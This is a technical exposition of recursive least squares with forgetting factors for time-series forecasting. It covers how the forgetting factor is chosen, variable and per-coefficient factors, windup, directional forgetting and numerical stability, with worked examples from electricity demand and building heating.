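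That gain depends on knowing which coefficient drifts and how fast. For ten coefficients, a full Q contains 55 separate numbers, compared with one for forgetting. McCulloch mentions an economic model with 21 coefficients whose Q had 231. Setting the covariances to zero leaves ten variances, but then the choice of measurement scale matters. If the slope of a building's demand against temperature changes by 0.01 kW per degree and the intercept stays the same, demand at 0 °C doesn't change in a model that uses Celsius but changes by 2.73 kW in one that uses kelvins.

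The two approaches also differ when the data stop containing information about a coefficient. A fixed Q adds the same amount to that coefficient's variance at every step, while forgetting multiplies the variance by 1/λ. This repeated multiplication leads to windup, which a later section covers.

For a mean, recursive least squares with forgetting and the Kalman filter agree exactly in the steady state. With forgetting, P settles at 1−λ after each update, so the implied step variance is (1/λ − 1)(1−λ), or (1−λ)²/λ, which is Muth's condition again. For any fixed step variance, there is therefore a λ that gives the same long-run forecasts as the Kalman filter.

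With several regressors, least squares with forgetting and the Kalman filter generally differ, even in the long run. Niedźwiecki's 2008 conference paper *Optimal and Suboptimal Smoothing Algorithms for Identification of Time-varying Systems* compares them when every coefficient takes independent steps of the same size. Forgetting corrects all combinations of coefficients at the same speed, while the Kalman filter corrects a combination faster when the regressors contain more information about it. At their best settings, the two are equally accurate only if the regressors vary equally in every direction.

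One of Niedźwiecki's simulations has two regressors, the current and previous values of a series, with a correlation of 0.8. The sum of the two values varies nine times as much as their difference, so the Kalman filter corrects the sum of the coefficients three times as fast as their difference. By Niedźwiecki's formulas, which fit the simulations well, the Kalman filter's mean squared coefficient error is 0.0179, 11% lower than the 0.0200 for forgetting. By the same approximations, the RMSE of the forecasts improves by only about 0.2%, because most of the forecast error comes from noise in the outcomes. Niedźwiecki also warns against overrating the Kalman filter's advantage, since neither method is more appropriate when the coefficients don't follow a random walk.

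### Constant gain in economics

Economists use RLS with forgetting to model how people learn about the economy, and call it constant-gain learning. In Galimberti's notation, with b for the coefficients and M for the matrix, the update is

M(t) = M(t−1) + γ(xx′ − M(t−1))

b(t) = b(t−1) + γM(t)⁻¹x × e.

Setting γ = 1−λ and M = (1−λ)R turns the constant-gain recursion into RLS with forgetting. The constant in "constant gain" is γ, while the vector that multiplies the error still changes with x. Galimberti gives 0.02 as a typical γ for quarterly data, which means λ = 0.98 and a memory length of 50 quarters, or 12.5 years.

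McCulloch criticises constant gain for how it handles the early part of a series. When a forecaster starts with no knowledge of the mean, the best gain begins at 1 and declines towards its long-run value. The table compares the gains for a drifting mean with q/σ² = 0.01. In the last column, the forecaster starts from a guess and uses the long-run gain immediately.

| Observation | Kalman filter | RLS with forgetting, no initial guess | Constant gain from an initial guess |
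|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 2nd | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.095 |
| 5th | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.095 |
| 10th | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.095 |
| 20th | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Long run | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

McCulloch's adaptive least squares reproduces the Kalman column and extends it to regressions. It is RLS with a forgetting factor that changes over time,

λ(t) = 1/(1 + ρN(t−1)), where N(t) = λ(t)N(t−1) + 1 and N(0) = 0.

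Here ρ is the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, and N is the effective sample size. The forgetting factor changes over time, but there is still only one number to tune. The factor starts at 1, when there are no earlier data to discount, and falls to its long-run value.

McCulloch applied the method to monthly US inflation from June 1959 to November 2023, choosing ρ by maximum likelihood. With only a constant in the model, the long-run effective sample size was 3.4 months. Adding the previous month's inflation as a regressor raised it to 21.8 months, and using the previous four months raised it to 51.5. The model with only a constant had fitted short-lived fluctuations as lasting changes. A forgetting factor that suits one set of regressors may therefore be far too small when more are added.

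The forecasts also differed. Prices fell at an annual rate of 0.86% in November 2023, after a period of higher inflation. The constant-only model forecast 1.53% inflation at every horizon. The model with one lag, which McCulloch's tests favoured, forecast 1.33% for the next month and 3.30% in the long run. The declining gain contributed little to this difference, because after about 70 months the effective sample size is practically at its limit and the one-lag method becomes ordinary RLS with λ = 0.954.

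### Forecast variances and the choice of method

The Kalman filter also gives each one-step-ahead forecast a variance, σ²(1 + x′P⁻x). For a drifting mean in the steady state, this is σ²/λ, the minimum MSFE from the previous section. RLS can give the same quantity, with P/λ in place of P⁻, but it is the correct variance only if the coefficients drift as forgetting implies.

If the coefficients don't drift at all and λ is near 1, P is too large by a factor of 1+λ, or nearly two, because about half of it allows for drift that never happens. Intervals for the coefficients are then about 40% too wide. Forecast intervals are affected much less, because most of the forecast variance is noise in the outcome. With ten coefficients and λ = 0.99, they are only about 2% too wide.

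Other assumptions can matter more for forecast intervals. McCulloch's inflation errors were clearly not normal, and several were more than three standard deviations from zero, so intervals based on a normal distribution would miss some large errors. The drift ratio was also uncertain. Its inverse square root, which is the noise standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of a drift step, had a 95% confidence interval of 14.2 to 31.6 months.

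For point forecasts, forgetting is a sensible default when there is no particular reason to expect some coefficients to drift faster than others. It needs one setting, and a rough value is usually good enough. A fixed Q is worth the extra work when coefficients are likely to drift at different speeds, for example if a building's base load changes with its tenants but its response to temperature depends on walls that stay the same. A forecaster who doubts that any single forgetting factor will stay right can run several in parallel and combine the forecasts, as Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) do for French electricity demand in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*.

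## Choosing the forgetting factor from data

The standard way to choose λ is to test candidate values on historical data. The forecaster runs the recursion over the same data once for each candidate, saving every forecast as it would have been issued at the time. After dropping a burn-in period, they compute the RMSE of the saved forecasts and keep the λ with the lowest. This method needs only data, not the variance of the drift, which the formula for the best λ under drift requires and nobody knows in practice.

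It makes sense to space the candidates by memory length, because moving λ from 0.80 to 0.81 lengthens the memory only from 5 observations to 5.3, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it from 50 to 100. In the drifting-mean example, a memory half or twice the best length performs only a few percent worse, so eight lengths from 25 to 3,200, each double the last, are usually enough. The list should also include λ = 1, which weights all observations equally, to check whether forgetting helps at all.

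Bacher and colleagues use a numerical optimizer instead of a list of candidate values. In their example, it starts λ at 0.99 and searches between 0.7 and 0.9999, while also tuning the filter constant for temperature. It makes sense to tune both together because a badly chosen filter can make the coefficients drift, and a small λ would then partly compensate for the filter. For hourly forecasts, they suggest repeating the search every week or so, while the coefficients update every hour.

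### Why the errors must be out-of-sample

Choosing λ by in-sample error always leads to too much forgetting. For a model with only a constant, each update moves the estimate by (1−λ)e, where e is the forecast error, and leaves a residual of λe. A smaller λ therefore shrinks the residual even if it makes the forecasts worse. The table shows the mean squares, in units of the noise variance, when the true mean never changes.

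| λ | Forecast error | Residual after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.005 | 0.985 |
| 0.9 | 1.053 | 0.853 |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.333 |

Equal weights give the best forecasts, but the residuals keep shrinking as λ falls to 0, where the estimate equals the latest value. The discounted sum of squares that RLS minimizes has the same defect, and it also shrinks because a smaller λ reduces the weights.

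At longer horizons, the replay has to score the forecasts as they were issued, not the ones RLS recalculates for its updates. The recalculated forecasts use newer coefficients that have already adjusted to much of the same surprise, so scoring them would again make a small λ look better than it is.

### One λ or one for each horizon

Different horizons may need different values of λ, particularly when the model lacks an input. Suppose demand varies around a constant mean, with a correlation of 0.7 from one hour to the next, and the model contains only a constant. For one-hour forecasts, the best λ is about 0.2, which gives an RMSE 24% lower than equal weights. Although the true mean is constant, recent demand helps predict the next hour. At three hours ahead or more, the correlation is too weak to make up for the noise added by discounting older data, and the best λ is 1.

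Adding the latest demand as a regressor would deal with this better than a small λ, so a large difference between horizons is a reason to check the inputs first. Bacher and colleagues' package searches for one λ for all horizons, and their example scores only the 3- and 18-hour horizons to save time. Each horizon could have its own search, but choosing 42 values of λ risks more overfitting than choosing one, and neighbouring horizons usually share most of their errors. A reasonable compromise is to use one value for the first few hours and another for the rest.

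### When nothing changed in the tuning period

The replay uses the whole tuning period to choose λ, so the lowest RMSE slightly understates the error to expect on new data. To avoid this, the forecaster can choose λ on one stretch of data and measure the error on a later one, or choose λ again at every step using only the errors so far.

Bacher and colleagues point out a more serious problem. If little changes during the tuning period, the chosen λ is close to 1, and the model then adapts slowly when something does change.

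We can estimate how much accuracy we would lose by guarding against this. Suppose we choose λ = 0.999 from the replay for a model with ten coefficients. Using 0.99 instead raises the expected squared error by about 0.045σ² an hour while nothing changes. If the constant then jumps by one noise standard deviation, the lower value reduces the total squared error during the recovery by about 450σ². So 0.99 is the better choice if the forecaster expects such jumps more often than once every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The forecaster can't estimate that frequency from the replay if its data contain no jumps.

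The spring of 2020 was a severe test. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from an additive model, which sums one smooth curve per input. They fixed the shapes of the curves and used exponentially weighted least squares to rescale them. They chose the forgetting factor by RMSE on the last year of the training data, which ended in August 2019. The table gives the later RMSEs in megawatts.

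| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Exponential forgetting | 982 | 2,521 | 1,029 |
| Kalman filter with fixed drift variances | 979 | 2,351 | 1,002 |
| Same filter, told when the lockdown began | – | 1,902 | 854 |

Forgetting helped in all three periods, but in the first month of lockdown it reduced the error by only 15%. Obst and colleagues fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, so each model received one new observation a day. The filter in the last row greatly increased the uncertainty of its coefficients on the day the lockdown began, and its error that month was 25% lower than with forgetting. When the date of a change is known, as when new tenants move in, the forecaster can do the same by increasing P once and leaving λ unchanged.

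### Choosing the discount rate for economic series

Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, analysed the replay method mathematically for a series made of stationary noise plus a mean that may move. For each candidate discount rate, they forecast every value from the earlier ones, average the squared errors after a starting period, and keep the rate with the lowest average.

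As the series grows longer, the expected squared error with the chosen rate provably approaches that of the best fixed rate, even if the forecaster doesn't know how the mean moves. The proof covers a constant mean, a random walk, smooth trends and a single break. It applies only to long series and to estimating a mean, so it doesn't guarantee the same for a regression with ten coefficients or for a λ chosen from 100 observations.

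For a single break, we can work out which memory the method chooses. With a memory of N observations, noise in the estimate adds about σ²/(2N) to the squared error at each step. A break of size Δ adds about NΔ²/2 in total during the recovery, or NΔ²/(2T) per step when averaged over a series of length T. The sum is smallest when

N = (σ/Δ) × √T.

For a single break of one noise standard deviation in 2,000 hours of data, this gives a memory of 45 hours, or λ = 0.978. If the same break occurs in 8,000 hours of data, the memory doubles to 89 hours. The chosen λ therefore depends on how often breaks occurred in the tuning data as well as on their size.

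The same trade-off delays the response to a recent break. For a rolling window, Giraitis and colleagues find that the chosen window shrinks to the new data only after about (σ/Δ)√(3T) steps. For a break of one noise standard deviation, that is 24 steps in a series of 200 and 77 in a series of 2,000. Until then, the errors from the long stable period outweigh the few large errors since the break. Scoring only recent errors shortens the delay but makes the choice of λ noisier.

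Their simulations show roughly how well the method works in short series of 200 observations, with forecasts from the 100th onwards. The table gives the mean squared error for the λ chosen from the data and for the best and worst of six fixed values between 0.5 and 0.99. Each error is relative to that of a forecast that weights all past data equally.

| Simulated series | Chosen λ | Best fixed λ | Worst fixed λ |
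|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean | 1.085 | 1.003 | 1.947 |
| Mean jumps by one noise standard deviation | 0.791 | 0.751 | 1.352 |
| Mean drifts, with steps half the size of the noise | 0.212 | 0.196 | 0.592 |
| Random walk without noise | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.562 |

The chosen λ always forecasts nearly as well as the best fixed value, which a forecaster couldn't have known in advance. But when the mean is constant, choosing λ from so few errors raises the mean squared error by 8.5%.

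In another simulation, the mean is constant and the noise has a correlation of 0.7 from one step to the next. The chosen λ cuts the mean squared error by 37%, even though the underlying relationship does not change. A regression on the previous value, fitted with equal weights, cuts it by 44%. A low λ is therefore weak evidence that a relationship is drifting.

Giraitis and colleagues then forecast 97 quarterly US economic series from 1992 to 2008. Their benchmark was an equally weighted regression of each series on its own previous value. The ratio of the mean squared error of exponential smoothing with a chosen λ to that of the benchmark had a median of 0.979 and an average of 0.883 across the series. Exponential smoothing was significantly better for 22 series and significantly worse for 4. The average is lower than the median because a few series, mostly differences between interest rates,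 had very large gains.

Fixing λ at 0.95 for every series gave a median of 1.015 and an average of 2.0, with 19 series significantly better and 32 worse. This is good evidence for choosing λ separately for each series, but weaker evidence for discounting itself, because the smoothing method and the benchmark are different models and some of the gain may come from that difference.

In a draft of the same paper a year earlier, Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2012) also tested 94 UK series. The median RMSE relative to the same kind of benchmark was 0.925 in the 1990s and 0.962 in the 2000s. For the US it was 0.992 and 0.996, so the gain for a typical US series was less than 1%.

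### A forgetting factor that responds to errors

A fixed λ is a compromise between quiet periods and periods of change. An alternative is to lower λ when the forecasts get worse and raise it again when they improve.

Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie proposed a well-known rule of this kind in 1981. A new observation adds e²/(1 + x′Px) to the sum of squared errors, as in the derivation of RLS. Their rule chooses λ so that discounting removes the same amount, which keeps the discounted sum constant:

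λ(t) = 1 − e(t)² / (N₀σ²(1 + x′Px)).

The forecaster supplies the noise variance σ² and a normal memory length N₀. With N₀ = 100 and x′Px ignored because it is usually small, an error of one noise standard deviation gives λ = 0.99, three gives 0.91 and five gives 0.75. If the error is nearly zero, λ is nearly 1 and the model discounts past data very little. An error of ten standard deviations would give λ = 0, so the program needs a lower limit on λ.

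The rule uses only the size of the error, so a burst of noise can lower λ just as a real change does. Suppose a faulty meter causes five errors in a row of four standard deviations each. Each sets λ to 0.84, so after the fifth, the data from before the fault keep only 42% of their weight, compared with 95% under a fixed λ of 0.99. The five bad readings end up with 8% of the total weight instead of 5%, and the coefficients stay noisier until the model has accumulated enough new data. Averaging the squared errors over several hours before computing λ protects against a single bad reading, but it also delays the response to a real change.

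The signs of the errors help to distinguish a break in the mean from noise. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign until the estimate adjusts, while errors from pure noise are equally likely to be positive or negative. A rule based on the gradient of the squared error uses this difference. It calculates whether a slightly smaller λ would have made the latest forecast better or worse, then moves λ a small step in the better direction.

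For a model with only a constant, differentiating the update with respect to λ gives a simple result:

λ(t) = λ(t−1) − α × e(t) × s(t−1),

where s(t−1) = e(t−1) + λe(t−2) + λ²e(t−3) + …, and α is a small learning rate. If the new error has the same sign as the recent errors, the product is positive and λ falls. If it has the opposite sign, λ rises. With more regressors, the program has to keep track of how every coefficient depends on λ, but the principle is the same.

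In *Adaptive Learning of Smoothing Functions*, Ba, Sinn and colleagues (2012) forecast electricity demand with an additive model written as a linear regression. They updated its coefficients by RLS and adjusted λ using the gradient of the errors made before each update. They report that, on five years of data from the French utility EDF, the method followed changes better and forecast more accurately than state-of-the-art methods.

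The learning rate is hard to choose. If it's too small, λ barely responds, and if it's too large, λ can swing back and forth. Ba and colleagues use stability theory to derive upper limits for it. Noise can still cause wrong changes in λ, because errors four times as large can make the steps in λ up to sixteen times as large, in either direction. Persistent errors from a missing input also lower λ, as they do in a replay. *Gradient-based variable forgetting factor RLS algorithm in time-varying environments* (2005) instead takes its gradient from a formula for the mean squared error of RLS.

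In later work at EDF, Obst and colleagues cite the 2012 method but say that estimating the forgetting factor online leads to computational problems and potential instability, so they fixed theirs using a validation year. Yannig Goude is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes partly from someone who worked on the method. *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (Das, Keisler and colleagues, 2025), also from EDF, instead makes additive models adaptive with a state-space model, the family that includes the Kalman filter. For most forecasters, a fixed λ chosen from a replay is the safer place to start, and a variable λ is worth the extra settings only if it forecasts better out-of-sample.

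### Separate factors for separate coefficients

A λ that varies over time still discounts old data equally for every coefficient. This doesn't suit a truck's control system, which may need to estimate both the truck's mass and the slope of the road. The mass can vary by as much as 400% with the load but stays constant during a trip, while the slope changes continually. In *Recursive Least Squares With Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*, Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng (2004) gave mass and slope separate forgetting factors. In their road tests, the estimated mass was within 5% of the true value when the driving varied enough to be informative. They couldn't prove that the method converges.

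Fraccaroli, Peruffo and Zorzi (2015), in *A New Recursive Least-Squares Method with Multiple Forgetting Schemes*, derive a more general version. They begin by showing that the coefficients from ordinary RLS with forgetting minimize

(y − x′b)² + (b − β(t−1))′F(b − β(t−1)), with F = λR(t−1).

The first term is the squared error on the new observation. The second is a penalty for moving away from the old coefficients, which is larger in directions where past data contain more information. Fraccaroli and colleagues replace F with a matrix that discounts each entry of R separately. The rest of the recursion keeps its form:

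R(t) = F + xx′

β(t) = β(t−1) + R(t)⁻¹x × e.

On the diagonal of F, the entry for each coefficient is the old one multiplied by that coefficient's own λ. The off-diagonal entries describe how errors in two coefficients can offset each other, and it's less obvious how to discount them. Suppose R has rows (100, 40) and (40, 50), with factors of 0.99 and 0.9. The diagonal entries become 99 and 45. There are several options for the 40:

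- An older method, vector-type forgetting, multiplies it by the geometric mean of the two factors, which gives 37.8.
- The diagonal rule sets it to zero.
- The smaller-factor rule multiplies it by 0.9, which gives 36.
- A spline rule uses another blend of the two factors, closer to the smaller one than the geometric mean is.

Fraccaroli and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary forgetting in 500 simulated runs of 160 steps. Two of the model's four coefficients multiplied past outcomes and changed quickly, through eight successive transitions, while the other two multiplied an outside input and made one slow transition over the whole run. For each run and method, they tried twenty values of each factor between 0.1 and 1 and kept the values that gave the best one-step forecasts.

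As expected, the methods with two factors gave the fast coefficients the smaller one, and the single λ was in between. The three new rules explained about 5 percentage points more of the variance in the outcomes than the single λ. In the worst run, the single λ scored −100%, meaning its squared errors were twice those of a constant forecast at the series mean, while the new rules never fell below −55%.

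Part of that gain is automatic, because each new rule reduces to ordinary forgetting when its two factors are equal. Apart from differences in starting values, a search over 400 pairs therefore can't do worse than a search over 20 single values on the score that it maximizes. The comparison of estimated and true coefficients is better evidence, because the search didn't use it. The three new rules also did better on that comparison than both the single λ and vector-type forgetting, and the smaller-factor rule did best. However, the simulation gave the methods exactly the situation they were designed for, including information about which coefficients change quickly.

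Fraccaroli and colleagues say that choosing the factors is the challenging step. Testing every combination of ten candidate values for each of ten coefficients would take ten billion replays. Obst and colleagues had a similar problem with the drift variances in their Kalman filter, where ten variances with 31 possible values each gave about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations. They started with every variance at zero and repeatedly made the single change that most improved the fit, which took fewer than 10,000 evaluations. The same search would work for forgetting factors, though it may miss the best combination.

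Grouping the coefficients is simpler. For a building, the constant and the daily curve could share one factor, since both change with the residents' habits, and the weather coefficients could share another. Trying the same ten candidates for each group takes only 100 replays, and comparing the best pair overall with the best pair of equal factors shows how much the second factor helps.

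## When recursive estimation with forgetting fails

A forgetting factor that works well all winter can produce absurd forecasts the following autumn. Over the summer, the method keeps discounting the winter's heating data with no new heating data to replace them, a problem engineers call windup. Discounting causes windup, so a weighted regression refitted every hour would have it too. Discounting also makes the coefficients sensitive to outliers, and noisy when the memory is too short. Rounding errors, however, build up because of the recursion itself.

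### A summer without heating

Suppose we have subtracted hot water from a building's demand, leaving only heating. The model is demand = βu, where u is the number of degrees the outdoor temperature is below 15 °C, or zero on warmer days. The true β is 0.14 kW per degree. If u stays near 10 in spring and λ = 0.99, the information matrix R, here a single number, settles near 10²/0.01 = 10,000, and its inverse P near 0.0001.

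In summer u is zero, so the gain is zero and β doesn't change. But the algorithm still divides P by λ every hour. Over 100 hours, that multiplies P by 2.7 with λ = 0.99 and by 169 with λ = 0.95. With λ = 0.99, P is about 3 million after 100 days (2,400 hours).

In the first cool hour of autumn, u is 1. Suppose noise makes demand 0.5 kW higher than the model predicts. The gain, Pu/(λ + Pu²), is now almost exactly 1, so β jumps from 0.14 to 0.64. The forecast for a night at 5 °C goes from 1.4 to 6.4 kW. At the end of spring, the same reading would have moved β by only 0.00005. The result depends strongly on λ:

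| λ | Growth of P over the summer | Gain in the first cool hour | Next forecast for 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30 billion-fold | 1.00 | 6.4 kW |
| 0.995 | 168,000-fold | 0.89 | 5.9 kW |
| 0.999 | 11-fold | 0.0001 | 1.4 kW |

One very cold hour corrects most of the error in β, because a reading at u = 10 carries 100 times as much information about β as one at u = 1. But by then the 24-hour model has already issued its forecasts for the first cold night. A rolling window shorter than the summer would do no better, since it would contain no heating data and couldn't determine β.

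Windup can also affect a combination of coefficients even when every regressor keeps varying. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, give an example with two regressors that are always equal and have true coefficients of 0.4 and 1.4. Starting from zero, RLS settles on 0.9 for both. The forecasts are right because the estimates have the correct sum, but they will be wrong if the regressors ever stop being equal. Meanwhile, P grows without limit in the direction of the difference between the coefficients.

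This does not show up in the forecast errors. Goel and colleagues prove that, with constant coefficients and no noise, the errors converge to zero whether or not the data contain information about every coefficient. A forecaster therefore has to monitor P, for example through its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. If this ratio keeps rising, the data are no longer providing information about some combination of coefficients.

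### Persistent excitation

The condition that rules out windup is persistent excitation. It requires a length N and two positive numbers a and b such that, for every starting time j,

aI ≤ Σ x(i)x(i)′ ≤ bI, summing from i = j to j + N.

Every stretch of N + 1 observations must contain at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of coefficients. A single sine wave provides enough information to estimate two coefficients, and white noise provides enough for any number.

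Under this condition, Goel and colleagues show that R never falls below

λᴺ(1−λ)a / (1−λᴺ⁺¹)

in any direction once the first N + 1 observations are in, so P stays bounded. With constant coefficients and no noise, the coefficient errors also shrink geometrically, at a rate of λ per step. Johnstone, Johnson and colleagues, in *Exponential convergence of recursive least squares with exponential forgetting factor*, prove the same kind of convergence and call persistent excitation "virtually necessary" for it.

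The guarantee can be too weak to be useful in practice. Heating returns every winter, so the heating input satisfies the definition with N equal to a year, or 8,760 hours. But with λ = 0.99, the lower limit on R is then only about 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ times a. For forecasting, the data need to vary enough within the memory length, which is only 100 hours here.

### Forgetting only where new data arrive

Ordinary forgetting discounts information in every direction, while each new observation adds information in only one. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, discount only the information that the new observation can replace. With one outcome per step, their method first computes

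R* = R − (1−λ) × Rxx′R / (x′Rx)

and then adds the observation as usual, R(t) = R* + xx′. The coefficients change by P(t)x × e, as before. Multiplying R* by x gives λRx, so the method discounts fully in the direction of x. For any direction c with c′Rx = 0, c′R* equals c′R and the method discounts nothing.

The matching step for P is

P* = P + ((1−λ)/λ) × xx′ / (x′Rx),

followed by the Sherman–Morrison update without a forgetting factor. The work is still of order p². If x is close to zero, the program skips the discounting, because dividing by x′Rx would be unsafe.

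We can try this on the building example with hot water included again, so that the model has a constant as well as a slope. Suppose that at the end of spring R has rows (100, 500) and (500, 3,000), that λ is 0.99, and that x is (1, 0) throughout the summer. Over 2,400 summer hours, ordinary forgetting raises the slope's entry in P from 0.002 to about 10 million, while directional forgetting lowers it to 0.0006. The slope becomes more certain under directional forgetting because the summer readings improve the estimate of the constant, which makes the remaining spring data more informative about the slope.

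This confidence is a mistake if someone replaces the heating system in July. Directional forgetting doesn't discount the spring's heating data over the summer, however long it lasts. In autumn it starts to discount them at the normal rate, so it adapts to the new system about as slowly as it would have in midwinter.

Goel and colleagues instead split R into its principal directions and discount only those in which the new x has a component above a threshold. In their test, three sine waves drove a model with ten coefficients, so the data carried information in only six directions. P stayed bounded under this rule but diverged under ordinary forgetting. Some coefficients were still wrong, as they would be with any method, because the data gave no information about them.

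A single λ that varies over time can't treat directions differently in this way. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (2026) describes a related problem in its own method, which forgets faster when the largest eigenvalue of its information matrix gets too big. Faster forgetting can leave the matrix uninformative in other directions, so the method adds directional forgetting.

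### Keeping a minimum of information

Another remedy is to stop R from decaying to zero. The starting value of P acts as a ridge penalty, but forgetting makes that penalty fade along with the old data. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Exponential Resetting and Cyclic Resetting Recursive Least Squares*, add a little of it back at every step:

R(t) = λR(t−1) + (1−λ)R∞ + xx′.

When x is zero for a long time, R approaches R∞, a matrix the forecaster chooses. In the heating example, setting R∞ to 100, which is 1% of the spring value, reduces the gain in the first cool hour to about 0.01. The unlucky reading then moves β from 0.14 to 0.145 instead of 0.64.

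The added term penalizes moving away from the latest coefficients. A standard ridge penalty pulls them towards zero instead, which would make the heating coefficient shrink all summer. Both penalties add information in every direction at once, so the Sherman–Morrison shortcut no longer works and the computation per update rises to order p³. With ten coefficients, the increase hardly matters. For larger models, the cyclic version adds one direction of R∞ at a time, which brings the computation back to order p².

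Lai and Bernstein tested both versions on a simulation with four coefficients, two of them oscillating, and λ = 0.9. For 500 steps in the middle, they cut the regressors to a tenth of their usual size and left the noise unchanged. Under ordinary forgetting, the eigenvalues of P rose above 100 and the estimates became erratic. Exponential resetting kept the eigenvalues at or below 1, and the cyclic version kept them below about 1.4. When the regressors had their normal size, all three methods performed almost identically.

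Osogami (2021), in *Second Order Techniques for Learning Time-series With Structural Breaks*, proposes a penalty that doesn't depend on the regressors' units and keeps computation at order p². The penalty measures the coefficients' size with the discounted information matrix, so it shrinks all of them except the intercept. It can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't prevent windup, because it fades at the same rate as the data.

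More simply, the program can reset P to a chosen value when it exceeds a limit, or stop both updating and discounting when the regressors carry too little information. Pausing works well if the whole system is idle. In the building, it would also stop the hot-water constant from following the residents' habits, so a directional method or a lasting ridge term is better there.

### What generalised forgetting guarantees

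*Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* puts these remedies into one framework. At each step the method subtracts a forgetting matrix F from the information before adding the new observation:

R(t) = R(t−1) − F + xx′.

The coefficient update stays the same. Each method corresponds to a choice of F, where R stands for R(t−1):

| Method | F |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forgetting | (1−λ)R |
| Forgetting only along x | (1−λ)Rxx′R/(x′Rx) |
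| Lasting ridge term | (1−λ)(R − R∞) |
| Resetting R to R∞ | R − R∞ at a reset, otherwise 0 |

The guarantees rest on four conditions:

1. F never adds information in any direction.
2. The information left after forgetting, R − F, stays above a fixed positive level in every direction.
3. P also stays above a fixed positive level, so the method never stops adapting.
4. The regressors are bounded and persistently exciting.

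With constant coefficients and no noise, the first two conditions ensure that a small initial error in the coefficients stays small. Adding the fourth makes the error converge to zero, and with all four it converges exponentially. If the coefficients drift and the data are noisy, but the drift and noise are bounded, the four conditions also ensure that the coefficient error eventually stays below a fixed limit.

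That limit can be very loose. For a discounted mean with λ = 0.99, no drift and noise that never exceeds 1 kW, the formula gives a limit of about 20 kW, even though a weighted average of such readings can't be wrong by more than 1 kW. The theorem is useful for ruling out methods that can diverge, but not for choosing among the rest.

*A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020), which proposes another remedy for windup, notes that researchers have studied the problem mainly by checking whether P stays bounded. A bounded P prevents absurd forecasts, but a forecaster still has to compare out-of-sample errors to find out which remedy gives the best forecasts.

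### When the memory is too short

Even if every regressor varies, the coefficients mostly follow noise unless the equal-variance sample size, (1+λ)/(1−λ), is several times the number of coefficients.

Even a large enough sample can give poor estimates if it covers only part of a cycle. Stotsky points out that over a short window a slow sine wave looks like a straight line and a slow cosine looks like a constant. Suppose we fit a constant and one daily wave to six hourly readings around the peak. Over those hours the cosine only varies between 0.79 and 0.99, so its effect is hard to separate from the constant. Small changes in the data then produce large changes in the coefficients, a problem called ill-conditioning. The standard error of the cosine's coefficient is about five times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with 0.29 times for a full day of readings. The fit looks good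 near the peak, but the standard error of the forecast for midnight is more than nine times the standard deviation of the noise.

The simplest remedies are to raise λ or use fewer regressors. Stotsky suggests changing the shape of the weights instead. The newest observations get large weights that fall quickly with age. The weights then drop sharply and decline slowly over a long tail of older data. The recent data are supposed to make the estimates responsive, while the tail keeps R well-conditioned.

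In Stotsky's example, the model fits daily temperatures in Stockholm with a constant and 17 waves, which take 35 coefficients. The window covers 400 days. The two newest readings have weights of 1 and 0.89, while the weights on older readings start at about 0.08 and shrink by 1% a day. By the formula for a weighted mean, all these weights together are equivalent to about 45 equally weighted readings. A forgetting factor of 0.89 throughout would be equivalent to only 17, fewer than the number of coefficients, so the slowly shrinking tail does help. But ordinary forgetting with λ = 0.99 in the same window is equivalent to about 190.

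Stotsky reports that the segmented weights fitted the temperatures much better than ordinary weights with λ = 0.99, but this is weak evidence that they forecast better. The segmented weights give the two newest days 19% of the total weight instead of 2%, so the curve would pass closer to those days' temperatures even if its forecasts got worse. Stotsky also shows 30-day forecasts of the seasonal trend, with most of the later temperatures inside the forecast intervals, but compares the two weightings only on fit.

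### Rounding errors

In exact arithmetic, P is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that x′Px is positive for every nonzero x. Rounding errors can make the stored P lose both properties. If x′Px becomes negative, the gain can have the wrong sign and push the coefficients away from the solution.

The risk is greatest after windup, because the update then subtracts two huge, nearly equal numbers. In the heating example with λ = 0.98 and a summer of 95 days, P reaches about 2 × 10¹⁶, where neighbouring numbers in standard double precision are 4 apart. In the first cool hour, λ + P therefore rounds to exactly P. The gain is then exactly 1, and the new P is P − P = 0 instead of about 1. Every later gain is also zero, so β stays at 0.64 permanently.

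Windup causes similar trouble in larger models. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues with the same ten-coefficient model and λ = 0.999, P became so ill-conditioned that rounding errors made the estimates diverge.

When the data are informative, forgetting also makes rounding errors decay. An error in P corresponds to an error in R, and each step multiplies R by λ. With λ = 0.99, an isolated rounding error therefore loses half its effect in 69 steps. Without forgetting, the error stays in R permanently, although it matters less as R grows. But Ljung and Ljung (1985), in *Error propagation properties of recursive least-squares adaptation algorithms*, showed that some versions of RLS are stable against rounding errors and others are exponentially unstable. Yang (1994), in *A note on the error propagation analysis of recursive least squares algorithms*, later corrected some statements in this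 literature.

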